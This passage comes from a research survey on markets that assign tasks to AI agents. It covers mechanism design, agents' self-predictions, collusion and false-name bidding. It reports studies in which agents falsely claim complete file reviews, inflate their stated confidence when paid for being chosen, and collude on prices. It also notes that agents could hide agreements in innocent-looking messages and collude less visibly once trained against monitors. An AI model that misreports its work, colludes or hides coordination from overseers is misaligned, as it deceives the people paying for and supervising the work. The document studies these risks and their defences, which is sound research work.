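A, B and C would break even at 4, 3.33 and 6, so B would win, as it should. If A believed that it never failed, it would bid 2 and win instead. The lowest bid isn't always the best choice, even when the agents' beliefs are accurate. An agent with a cost of 0.5 and a 20% chance of success would bid 2.5 and beat B, though its work would be worth only 4 on average. This can't happen in *MarketBench*'s theoretical model, where every agent knows for certain whether it will succeed.

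Fradkin and Krishnan tested six real models on 93 tasks from SWE-bench Lite, a collection of real problems in open-source Python software with tests that check each fix. Before any attempt, each model predicted its chance of success and its token use.

| Model | Predicted success | Actual success | Predicted tokens | Actual tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 76.5% | 80.6% | 14,774 | 35,820 |
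| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75.8% | 77.4% | 18,333 | 53,085 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 92.9% | 80.6% | 1,801 | 55,969 |
| GPT-5.2 | 63.2% | 80.6% | 2,909 | 25,036 |
| GPT-5.2-pro | 66.3% | 79.6% | 2,647 | 3,970 |
| GPT-5-mini | 61.4% | 75.3% | 2,595 | 28,276 |

All six underestimated their token use, Gemini by a factor of about 30. Five of the six also underestimated their success, but this may be partly because the question asked about "one attempt", while the environment for the actual attempts let the model run tests and revise its work. In a weaker environment that allowed only one patch per attempt, GPT-5.2 tried 50 of these tasks and solved 24, even with a second attempt at those it failed. Its prediction of 63% was too low for the first environment and too high for the second, so an agent needs to consider its tools as well as its model when it predicts its success.

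An allocator can learn an agent's overall success rate from past work, but it needs the agent to say which tasks it can solve. Only the two Claude models predicted this better than a constant forecast that used the model's overall success rate for every task. When Fradkin and Krishnan told each model its past success rate and its usual error, the average prediction rose from 72.7% to 80.6%, close to the actual 79.0%, but the predictions for individual tasks were still slightly worse than the constant forecast.

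### A market built on those predictions

Fradkin and Krishnan then turned the predictions into bids. In a simulated auction, one model at a time faced a random price between $0 and $1, and got the job at that price if its bid was lower. This rule is truthful. A failure carried a penalty of $2, so the program calculated the break-even bid as

bid = (token cost + 2 × (1 − p)) / p.

At GPT-5.2's average prediction, this comes to more than $1, which is too high to win. GPT-5.2 won only 5.4% of its auctions and earned $0.006 per task. It would have earned $0.385 per task if it had known exactly which tasks it could solve. Gemini won 84.6% of its auctions and earned the most, $0.303 per task.

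The published profit apparently doesn't deduct the full $2 for each of Gemini's failures, so it may overstate the reward for overconfidence. If Gemini won solvable and unsolvable tasks equally often, its penalties would come to about $0.33 per task, leaving a profit of roughly $0.05.

In another experiment, all six models competed for 50 of the tasks in the weaker environment. Each model named a price and a chance of success, and a program calculated a score from these, the expected cost and a penalty for failure. The model with the highest score got the task, and if it failed, a different model could try. Fradkin and Krishnan paid all the running costs, so no model risked any money.

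| How the tasks were assigned | Solved, out of 50 |
|---|---|
| Market, first run | 29 |
| Market, second run | 23 |
| Market, with models told their past record | 28 |
| GPT-5.2-pro assigns each task | 27 |
| GPT-5.2 does every task | 24 |

The same market solved 29 tasks in one run and 23 in the next, a difference as large as any other in the table, so the experiment can't rank these methods. The central router solved 27, compared with 23 in the second market run, which matched its conditions most closely. Fradkin and Krishnan attribute the weak second run mainly to Gemini, which bid aggressively and won tasks that it then failed. The environment mattered more than the method of assignment, since GPT-5.2 alone solved 37 of these tasks when it could run tests and revise.

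### Who gets to review the contract?

Agents gained nothing by exaggerating in the *MarketBench* predictions. *EAIR* (Ma, Shukla and colleagues, 2026), a study of how teams of company agents fail, gave some agents a reason to exaggerate. In each of 240 episodes, one agent chose which of three others would review a software contract worth $180,000 a year. The candidates were a legal specialist, a commercial specialist and a generalist, and each described its own ability and how soon it could finish. All three ran on the same model in each episode, and the study tested ten models. Only the legal specialist could look up the company policies needed to recognise the most serious defect, a clause about where the supplier could send data.

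In 149 episodes (62.1%), the work went to another agent. The generalist received 57.1% of the reviews and caught the clause in 35.4% of them, while the legal agent caught it in 84.1% of the reviews it received.

To check whether the candidates had exaggerated, Ma and colleagues also had each model review the contract alone in each role, for 90 reviews in all. They converted self-ratings of low, medium and high into 0.33, 0.66 and 1, then subtracted the average score from the solo reviews. The commercial agent overrated itself by 0.148 on average. The generalist's average gap was −0.001, although its instructions gave it an incentive to win work. These figures depend on treating "high" as a claim to a perfect score, and overrating and underrating can cancel out in an average. Still, they are not evidence that the generalist won most of the work by systematic exaggeration.

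The deadline is a better explanation. The choosing agent had been told to finish within 12 hours, while the legal agent's instructions led it to give a cautious estimate of several days. When Ma and colleagues removed the time pressure on the choosing agent, misrouting fell from 77% to 20%. Accurate self-ratings are of little use when the allocator gives speed more weight than competence.

In 30 of the episodes, the candidates could revise their bids once in competition with each other. The generalist's wording became more assertive in 12 episodes and less assertive in 7. If changes in either direction were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would occur about 36% of the time. Agents never revised their bids without competing, so even a clear shift might have come from revising rather than from competition. Misrouting in these episodes was 16.7 percentage points lower than in the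 standard condition, with a 95% confidence interval from 40.0 points lower to 3.3 points higher.

This is only weak evidence that competition causes exaggeration, but the test is too small to rule it out. A single round also gives agents little chance to notice that confident bids win. Ma and colleagues list exaggeration that grows over many rounds as a separate risk, but didn't test it.

### Reports of work that never happened

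An agent can also misstate its performance after it finishes a job. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) gave twelve models five review jobs, such as a security audit of a billing service. Each job involved between 100 and 519 files, few enough to fit in every model's context window. The researchers asked the agent to report how it had scoped its review, and their instructions didn't encourage dishonesty.

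Smyth and colleagues compared each final report with the log of what the agent had opened. They counted a file as read if at least one line unique to it had reached the model. Even by this lenient standard, agents left at least one file unread in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. Of those incomplete reviews, 80.4% ended in a misleading report, with 52.8% falsely claiming that the review was complete and 27.5% not mentioning the gap. The misleading share ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6-luna.

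Smyth and colleagues had planted defects in the files. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of these defects, while agents that had opened every file missed 32.4%.

When agents were required to pass parts of the job to other agents, more runs covered every file, and the share of all runs that falsely claimed completeness fell from 34.5% to 16.3%. But among runs that still left files unread, the share with misleading reports rose from 80.7% to 93.8%. An agent that hires others may therefore pass on a claim of completion that nobody has checked.

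Smyth and colleagues designed the jobs to make thorough review demanding, mainly by testing them on Claude Opus, so these percentages don't describe agents' work in general. The definition of overclaiming also doesn't cover intent. One explanation they offer is that training rewards reports that look successful, because whoever scores them can't see whether the work was done. Another is that models nearly always did what they reported during training, so they didn't learn to distinguish finishing a job from saying it was finished.

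### Payments for completion need an outside check

Either way, an allocator that pays for completed work can't rely on the agent to say whether it is complete. In the example at the start of this section, A receives 5 if it succeeds and pays 15 if it fails. If the allocator takes A's word for the result, A can always report success and receive 5. After its cost of 2, it earns 3 however often it fails, the same profit it could make by lying under VCG. It could earn 5 by reporting success without doing the work.

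*Error-Aware Reverse Auction Mechanism for Large Language Model Routing* (Chen, Xin and colleagues, 2026) uses the same payments as Porter and colleagues, but bases them on the buyer's check of the work instead of the true result. The buyer commits to the check before the bidding, so it can't reject good work later to save money. Honest bidding is then each agent's best strategy, provided that the agent can't learn anything from its rivals' bids about how the buyer will judge its work.

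But an honest agent now bids on its chance of passing the check rather than its chance of doing the job properly. Suppose A still succeeds only half the time, but 95% of its attempts pass because its faulty work is convincing. If both agents truthfully report everything the mechanism asks for, A's bid is worth 19 − 2 = 17, which beats B's 15. A makes an average profit of 2, and the allocator pays 19 − 15 = 4 on average for work worth 10. With a perfect check, the allocator would have paid B the same amount for work worth 18.

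A check that relies on the agent's final report would often fail in this way, and asking the agent to check its own work helps only a little. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026), Gemini reviewed its finished work and put its chance of success at 77%, when only 22% of its attempts had succeeded. Telling agents to look for bugs tended to make such estimates more accurate but didn't remove the overconfidence.

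Software tests like those in *MarketBench* are a better basis for payment where they exist. An allocator can use logs to catch an agent that skipped part of the work, but not one that did it badly. Agents that opened every file still missed about a third of the planted defects. An allocator could also plant its own defects. Agents in the overclaiming study reported 83.2% of the defects whose evidence they had read in full and only 1.8% of the others, so finding a planted defect is good evidence that an agent read the relevant files.

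### Telling error from strategy

A researcher cannot tell from a single bid whether an agent that overstates its ability has misjudged itself or is exaggerating to win. To find out, the researcher has to change the incentive and see whether the stated ability changes.

| Comparison | An agent that misjudges itself | An agent that exaggerates to win |
|---|---|---|
| A neutral question, then a reward for being chosen | Gives the same report | Raises its report |
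| Working alone, then bidding against others | Gives the same self-rating | Raises its self-rating, but performs no better |
| The same evidence with different payoffs | Gives the same report | Changes its report to suit the payoff |

Suppose agent A succeeds 50% of the time, puts its chances at 70% when asked neutrally, and says 85% when a higher figure could win it the task. Then 20 points of its overstatement are error and 15 are a response to the incentive. The tests of Audited Pivot Scoring compared reports with and without such an incentive, and found that models raised their stated confidence when selection brought a reward. By contrast, most of the *MarketBench* predictions were too low, which is hard to explain as an attempt to win work. Ma and colleagues' solo reviews provide a measure of ability against which an agent's stated confidence can be compared.

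In *The Confidence Game*, Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti told a model its true chance of success on each task. The model earned a fee whenever the user delegated a task to it. It claimed high confidence on 56% of the tasks it had been told it would probably fail, and poor estimates of its own ability can't explain these claims. On real tasks, where the model had to judge its own chances, the fee also made its reports less accurate and less informative.

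Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, found that models were overconfident and did not benefit from it. They offered models a series of nine coding contracts that paid $1 for success and cost $1 for failure. A model could decline any contract, and the tasks were chosen so that accepting all of them would earn nothing on average. Every model overestimated its chances of success and made decisions roughly in line with its estimates. GPT-4.1 accepted nearly every contract and made almost no profit. Since the models' own estimates led them into bad contracts, poor self-knowledge is a more natural explanation than strategic misreporting.

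Claude 3.5 Sonnet learned to decline about half the contracts, which raised its profits, but its stated confidence fell much less than its acceptance rate. Barkan and colleagues interpret this as risk aversion. It could also mean that the model acted on a somewhat different probability from the one it stated. An allocator may therefore learn more from which contracts an agent accepts with its own money at stake than from the probability it states.

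An agent may change its report because a prompt about competing for work leads it to write more confidently, not because it calculated its advantage. A researcher could check this by rewarding low reports instead, keeping the rest of the wording as similar as possible. If the agent then lowers its report, it is responding to the payoff rather than the tone.

Training can blur the distinction further. A model whose training rewarded confident claims may make them even when the prompt offers no reward for them. Its neutral report would then already be inflated, and the inflation would appear as error in all three comparisons.

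The remedy depends on why an agent misstates its ability. If the error is stable, an allocator can correct it using the agent's past results, as Agora does with its models' stated confidence. But Zhou and colleagues warn that such corrections depend on good data and may not carry over to unfamiliar tasks, where they suggest falling back on the strongest agent. If the agent is exaggerating to win, it can exaggerate more once it learns about the correction, so the allocator has to change what the agent earns by exaggerating.

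## Can groups of agents beat a truthful mechanism together?

Under a truthful mechanism, no agent gains from its own misreport, but one agent can misreport to benefit another, and the two can share the proceeds. In the running example, C wins no task, but its report helps set the winners' VCG payments. If C raises its reported cost for task 2 from 7 to 12, the assignment stays the same, but the least cost of doing the work without A rises from 10 to 15, so A receives 12 instead of 7. B's payment rises from 4 to 6.

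C loses nothing by lying, so A can pay C for the lie with any part of its extra 5. B gains 2 without knowing about the deal. If C raised only its report for task 2 even further, A would gain nothing more, because without A the allocator could give task 1 to C and task 2 to B for a total of 15. C can remove that alternative by also raising its report for task 1.

| C's reported costs | A receives | B receives | Allocator pays |
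|---|---|---|---|
| 6 and 7 (honest) | 7 | 4 | 11 |
| 6 and 12 | 12 | 6 | 18 |
| 1,000 and 1,000 | 1,000 | 997 | 1,997 |

*A Cooperative Approach to Collusion in Auctions*, by Bachrach, Zadimoghaddam and Key, describes the general case for a buyer who needs a path through a network and pays the owner of each link. A group of owners can obtain any price it likes if every path uses a link that one of its members owns. The two tasks here need two agents, so any two of A, B and C form such a group.

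Collusion is also easier to sustain under VCG than under pay-as-bid. Under VCG, A keeps reporting its true cost of 5, so C could take task 2 only by reporting less than 6 for work that costs it 7. Under pay-as-bid, A would have to raise its own bid to profit from C's lie. If A asked for 11.9, C could break the deal, ask for 11 and earn 4. *Revenue Failures and Collusion in Combinatorial Auctions and Exchanges with VCG Payments* (Conitzer and Sandholm, 2006) gives examples in which extra colluding bidders greatly raise a buyer's cost under VCG but not under a first-price rule.

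C still has to trust A to pay its share, and larger groups may disagree about the split. Bachrach and colleagues found path auctions in which, however the group divides the money, some members would do better by leaving and colluding among themselves.

### One owner under many names

An owner can also collude with itself by registering one agent under several names. In the earlier example, a generalist would do a ten-step job for 20. A single company that can do each step at a cost of 1 wins under one name and receives 20. If it instead registers ten agents that each offer one step for 1, it receives 110 in total, as ten separate specialists would. If all ten report a cost of zero, each receives 20, for a total of 200.

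The trick works even for a company that should lose. If each step costs the company 3, the generalist is cheaper, but the company can still win by reporting a cost of zero under each of its ten names. It then collects 200 for work that costs it 30.

Yokoo, Sakurai and Matsubara (2002), in *The Effect of False-name Bids in Combinatorial Auctions*, studied this problem when a false name required little more than a new e-mail address. An AI agent's owner may need only another copy of the program and a new account. They proved that no auction for bundles can always be efficient and also make it best for everyone to bid honestly under one name. The argument fits in a small example about selling two goods:

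1. One bidder offers 12 for the pair and nothing for a single good. Two others want one good each and value it at 10, so an efficient rule sells to them.
2. Either of these two would still win with a claimed value just above 2, so a truthful rule can't charge either of them more than 2.
3. A bidder who values both goods at 10 each could imitate the two winners by using two names. To remove that temptation, the rule must charge it no more than 4 under one name.
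4. A bidder who values the goods at only 5 each should lose to the offer of 12. But it can claim to value them at 10 each and buy both for 4, so the rule isn't truthful after all.

Bidding under false names doesn't help under VCG if the tasks or goods are substitutes, which roughly means that a bidder never needs one to benefit from another. The running example meets this condition because each agent does at most one task. If A registers a fictitious agent that loses, the fictitious agent at most gives the allocator another way to do the work without A, which never raises A's payment.

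*The Lovely but Lonely Vickrey Auction* (Ausubel and Milgrom) lists four weaknesses that help explain why sellers rarely use VCG: low revenue, revenue that can fall when more bidders take part, collusion among losers, and bidding under false names. In one example, a bidder offers $2 billion for a pair of radio licences, and two others value a single licence at $0.5 billion each. The two should lose, but if each bids $2 billion for one licence, both win and pay nothing, because neither's presence then leaves the other bidders worse off. If one of them dropped out, the seller would collect $2 billion.

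All four weaknesses disappear if every bidder treats the licences as substitutes. This condition still doesn't protect the allocator from C, because C's lie benefits a winner rather than a group made up only of losers.

### Learners that pay each other

Side payments don't require the owners to negotiate. Kolumbus, Halpern and Tardos (2024), in *Games with Payments between Learning Agents*, study owners who each use a no-regret learner and can instruct it to pay other learners for particular bids. Owners set these payments once, before the learners enter a long series of auctions for the same item.

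In a second-price auction, the runner-up earns nothing whatever it bids, as long as it loses, so a tiny payment is enough to change its bid. For task 1, suppose the highest permitted bid is 10, and A's program pays B's program a hundredth of a unit whenever B bids 10. B can't profitably win against A's bid of 2, so it learns to bid 10. A wins and receives 10 instead of 3.

Kolumbus and colleagues prove that if nobody makes side payments in a second-price auction, at least one owner gains by starting to make them. In a sale, these payments can lead to an equilibrium in which all programs except the winner bid zero and the seller earns revenue only while the programs are still learning. To keep other owners from buying the winner's cooperation in turn, the winner's owner also commits its program to large payments whenever it bids anything but its true value.

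First-price auctions are unstable too, at least when the learners are mean-based, but the seller keeps some revenue. Suppose two bidders value an item at 1 and 0.5. Without side payments, the price settles near 0.5. With them, the stronger bidder does best by offering to pay the weaker one 0.25 whenever the weaker one bids zero. The weaker bidder can't bid zero every time, because the stronger one would then bid almost nothing and be easy to beat. Both therefore vary their bids between 0 and 0.25.

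| | Without payments | With payments |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger bidder's profit | 0.50 | 0.56 |
| Weaker bidder's profit | 0 | 0.25 |
| Seller's revenue | 0.50 | about 0.10 |

The first two rows come from the paper's formulas, and the revenue follows from its bid distributions. The weaker bidder wins about 18% of the auctions, so the side payments reduce the total value created as well as the seller's revenue. In simulations of 100,000 auctions, the programs' bids matched the predicted distributions closely.

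The theory assumes that owners know each other's values and leave the payment instructions unchanged long enough for the programs to learn. A market where identical jobs arrive all day and agents have their own payment accounts would nearly meet these conditions. Kolumbus and colleagues don't model how owners would find the payment instructions.

### What language models have done in auctions

*Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) reports an early test without side payments or messages. In March 2024, two copies of GPT-4 bid against each other in 300 first-price auctions per run. Both valued the item equally, so in a single auction, competition should push both bids up to that value. After each auction, each agent learned whether it had won and what bid would have been enough to win. It also saw up to 100 past rounds and could leave notes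 for itself.

Fish and colleagues told every agent to maximise long-run profit and explore different strategies. They varied only a reminder in the opening text, which was either that lower bids mean lower payments and so higher profits when the agent wins, or that higher bids make winning more likely. They ran each version twelve times.

Agents given the second reminder bid close to the item's full value and each earned an average of 0.6% of that value per auction. Agents given the first reminder often bid well below the value and earned an average of 11.5% each, which left the seller with about 77%. If both agents had bid 77% every time, either could have almost doubled its immediate profit by bidding slightly more and winning every auction.

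Both reminders were true, and neither mentioned cooperation. An owner could easily write the first one without intending harm. Information about winning bids made Banchio and Skrzypacz's Q-learners compete, but these agents had it too, so providing it isn't a reliable remedy for language models.

The auction experiment doesn't show why the bids stayed low. The agents may have expected a rival to retaliate, or they may just have followed the hint. Fish and colleagues have better evidence on this from their main experiment, in which two agents set prices for competing products. When they rewound the simulation and replaced an agent's notes with a plan to avoid a price war, the agent set substantially higher prices.

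GPT-4 is now several generations old. In February 2026, Fish and colleagues repeated the pricing experiment, but not the auctions, with GPT-5.2. The average price was 1.79, between the competitive price of 1.47 and the monopoly price of 1.92.

Later studies have also mostly examined pricing. *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (Agrawal, Teo and colleagues, 2025) probably has the setting closest to a task market. Five sellers with a cost of $80 and five buyers with a value of $100 traded for 30 rounds, and the competitive price was $90. In the main tests, GPT-4.1 ran the sellers, which could message each other unless the researchers switched this off.

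| Condition | Average trade price | Sellers' total profit |
|---|---|---|
| No messages | $87.71 | $613 |
| Messages | $90.52 | $451 |
| Messages, with an overseer reading them | $86.24 | $365 |
| Messages, with pressure from the chief executive | $96.26 | $378 |
| Messages, overseer and pressure | $96.16 | $450 |

Sellers that could talk to each other asked for higher prices, and another model that scored their reasoning rated them as more coordinated. They earned less on average, which implies that they sold less, but profits varied so much between sessions that the difference in earnings may be chance.

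The effect of pressure is clearer. Sellers under pressure received a message from the chief executive threatening to decommission them if they didn't maintain healthy margins. The overseer could get sellers' licences revoked for collusion, but its presence hardly changed these sellers' prices. An owner's instructions can therefore influence sellers more than the market's rules do, even when the owner never asks for collusion.

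No comparable experiment appears to have tested whether language models collude when they bid for tasks under VCG. C's lie would be a harder test than a low bid in a first-price auction, because C gains only if it recognises that its losing report is worth something to A.

### Agreement, adaptation and resemblance

High prices from several agents can have different causes. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) distinguishes explicit collusion, in which agents openly discuss a joint strategy, from tacit collusion, in which each agent learns from the others' actions that competing hard doesn't benefit it. Agents can also hide an agreement in innocent-looking messages or in the bids themselves. C's deal with A is explicit. Fish and colleagues' pricing agents probably colluded tacitly, since they tended to respond to a rival's price cut by cutting their own prices.

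Copies of one model can also bid alike without reacting to each other, for example if they all add the same profit margin by default. Random errors in their bids can also raise the lowest bid if the copies share those errors. Suppose two agents' bids for a task are each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 10. The lower bid averages 3.33 if the bids are independent and 5 if they are always identical.

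In *Collusion with Competitive Marginals*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured this resemblance in 20 models that bid in simulated first-price auctions, each under three prompts. After they removed the part of each bid that public information could explain, the correlation between what remained was 0.053 for two copies of the same model and almost exactly zero for different models. A correlation that small would do an allocator little harm, but it would not reflect shared habits such as adding a profit margin.

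A researcher can separate these causes by changing one agent's situation and watching the others. If A can no longer pay C, C has no reason to keep its report at 12. A tacit colluder changes its bids when a rival starts to undercut it, while an agent that only shares a habit with its rivals keeps bidding as before.

Mixing different models should remove shared habits, but it may not stop collusion between agents that adapt to each other. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, found that two similar agents set prices 22% above the competitive level. This fell to 10% when one pursued only immediate profit, and to 7% when one had less access to its rival's past prices. But pairing a larger model with a smaller one left prices 21% above the competitive level, because the smaller model followed the larger one's lead. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026), which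 mixes models from different companies, concludes that variety as such doesn't reduce collusion.

In experiments by Keppo and colleagues, prices moved closer to the competitive level as the number of agents grew, though not steadily. Prices were 36% above that level with three agents, 11% with four and 3% with five.

### What the defences cost

The simplest protection is a reserve price, the most that the allocator will pay for a task. Suppose the allocator can get either task done elsewhere for 10 and treats this as another bid. If C reports 12 for task 2, A receives 10 instead of 12, and the total payment falls from 18 to 16. Even if all three agents collude, they can't get more than 20 in total. A lower reserve price limits overpayment further but can prevent useful work. With a reserve price of 4 per task, the allocator would leave task 2 undone, although A could do it for 5.

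The limit has to apply to each task. In the ten-step job, the generalist's offer already limits the cost of the whole job to 20, but the ten names still collect 200. A ceiling of 3 per step, like STAR's ceiling on unit costs, would reduce their total to 30.

Group-strategyproofness is the stronger requirement that no group can misreport in a way that makes at least one member better off and none worse off. VCG does not meet it, even where bidders cannot gain by using false names. Yokoo and colleagues give an example with two bidders who would each pay 8 for their favourite of two goods. If each pretends not to want the other good, both pay nothing.

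Fixed prices prevent groups from gaining by misreporting together. Suppose the allocator offers 4 for task 1 and 8 for task 2, and lets the agents choose in random order. C's report can't change the prices A is offered, and the allocator always pays 12. But C sometimes takes task 2 before A can, so the work costs 8.83 on average instead of 8. The allocator also has to guess prices without knowing the agents' costs. If it offered 4.5 for task 2, nobody would take it. An owner can also register extra names to improve its chance of choosing first, so a rule that resists groups may still reward false names.

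The usual definition of group-strategyproofness also doesn't cover side payments. *Leveraging Collusion In Combinatorial Auctions* notes that earlier work on collusion often assumes that colluders can't pay each other or can't make binding agreements. Agents that control digital wallets and can sign automatic contracts could do both.

Other rules are designed to deal with false names. In *Robust Combinatorial Auction Protocol Against False-Name Bids*, Yokoo, Sakurai and Matsubara (2000) designed an auction that keeps bidders honest without checking who they are. It isn't always efficient, which their later theorem shows is unavoidable, but in simulations it did better than selling everything as one bundle.

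An allocator that verifies owners can keep using VCG, but this doesn't remove an owner's real market power. Suppose one company secretly owns both A and C, and the reserve price is again 10. The company can raise the allocator's total payment from 11 to 16 by having C report 12 for task 2. If the allocator discovers the common owner and treats A and C as one bidder, honesty is again the company's best strategy. But VCG pays the company 10, because without the company the allocator would have to get task 2 done elsewhere. B's payment returns to 4, so the total is 14.

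Verification also shows how much competition there really is. Xu and colleagues found that 40 bidding identities in auctions for the right to assemble blocks of transactions on the Ethereum blockchain belonged to 23 operators. Counting operators instead of identities made a standard measure of market concentration about three and a half times as high. However, verification means that owners lose anonymity and somebody has to run the checks.

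Limiting communication can make explicit deals harder, but agents that do parts of the same job may need to talk. The agents in the experiments by Fish and colleagues also colluded without exchanging any messages. An allocator could hide past bids, since agents in the pricing experiments colluded less when one of them knew less about its rival. But bidders that learn by trial and error need such information to arrive at honest bids.

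Monitoring bids has the advantage of leaving the auction unchanged. Human bidders also use C's trick, which is known as cover bidding, and *Recurrent losers* (2026) looks for it in the networks of firms that bid for public contracts. A single report of 12 doesn't prove cover bidding, since C's cost might really be 12. It becomes suspicious if C asks for 7 whenever it has a chance of winning similar work. Even then, a learning program that stopped getting useful feedback could drift to 12 without colluding.

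Monitors also need to compare agents with each other because, as Xu and colleagues point out, an agent's bids can look normal on their own and still move together with a rival's. But honest bidders in the Ethereum auctions bid so much alike that a test strict enough to avoid false alarms would catch only very strong links.

It is also hard to penalise the right agents. In the running example, A pays C to lie and B profits innocently. A fine on everyone who gained would punish B, and it would miss C unless the allocator could trace the side payment. Competition authorities reward colluders who report their partners, and *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) considers how such measures might carry over to AI agents. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* warns that training agents until a monitor no longer finds suspicious messages would encourage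 them to collude in less visible ways.
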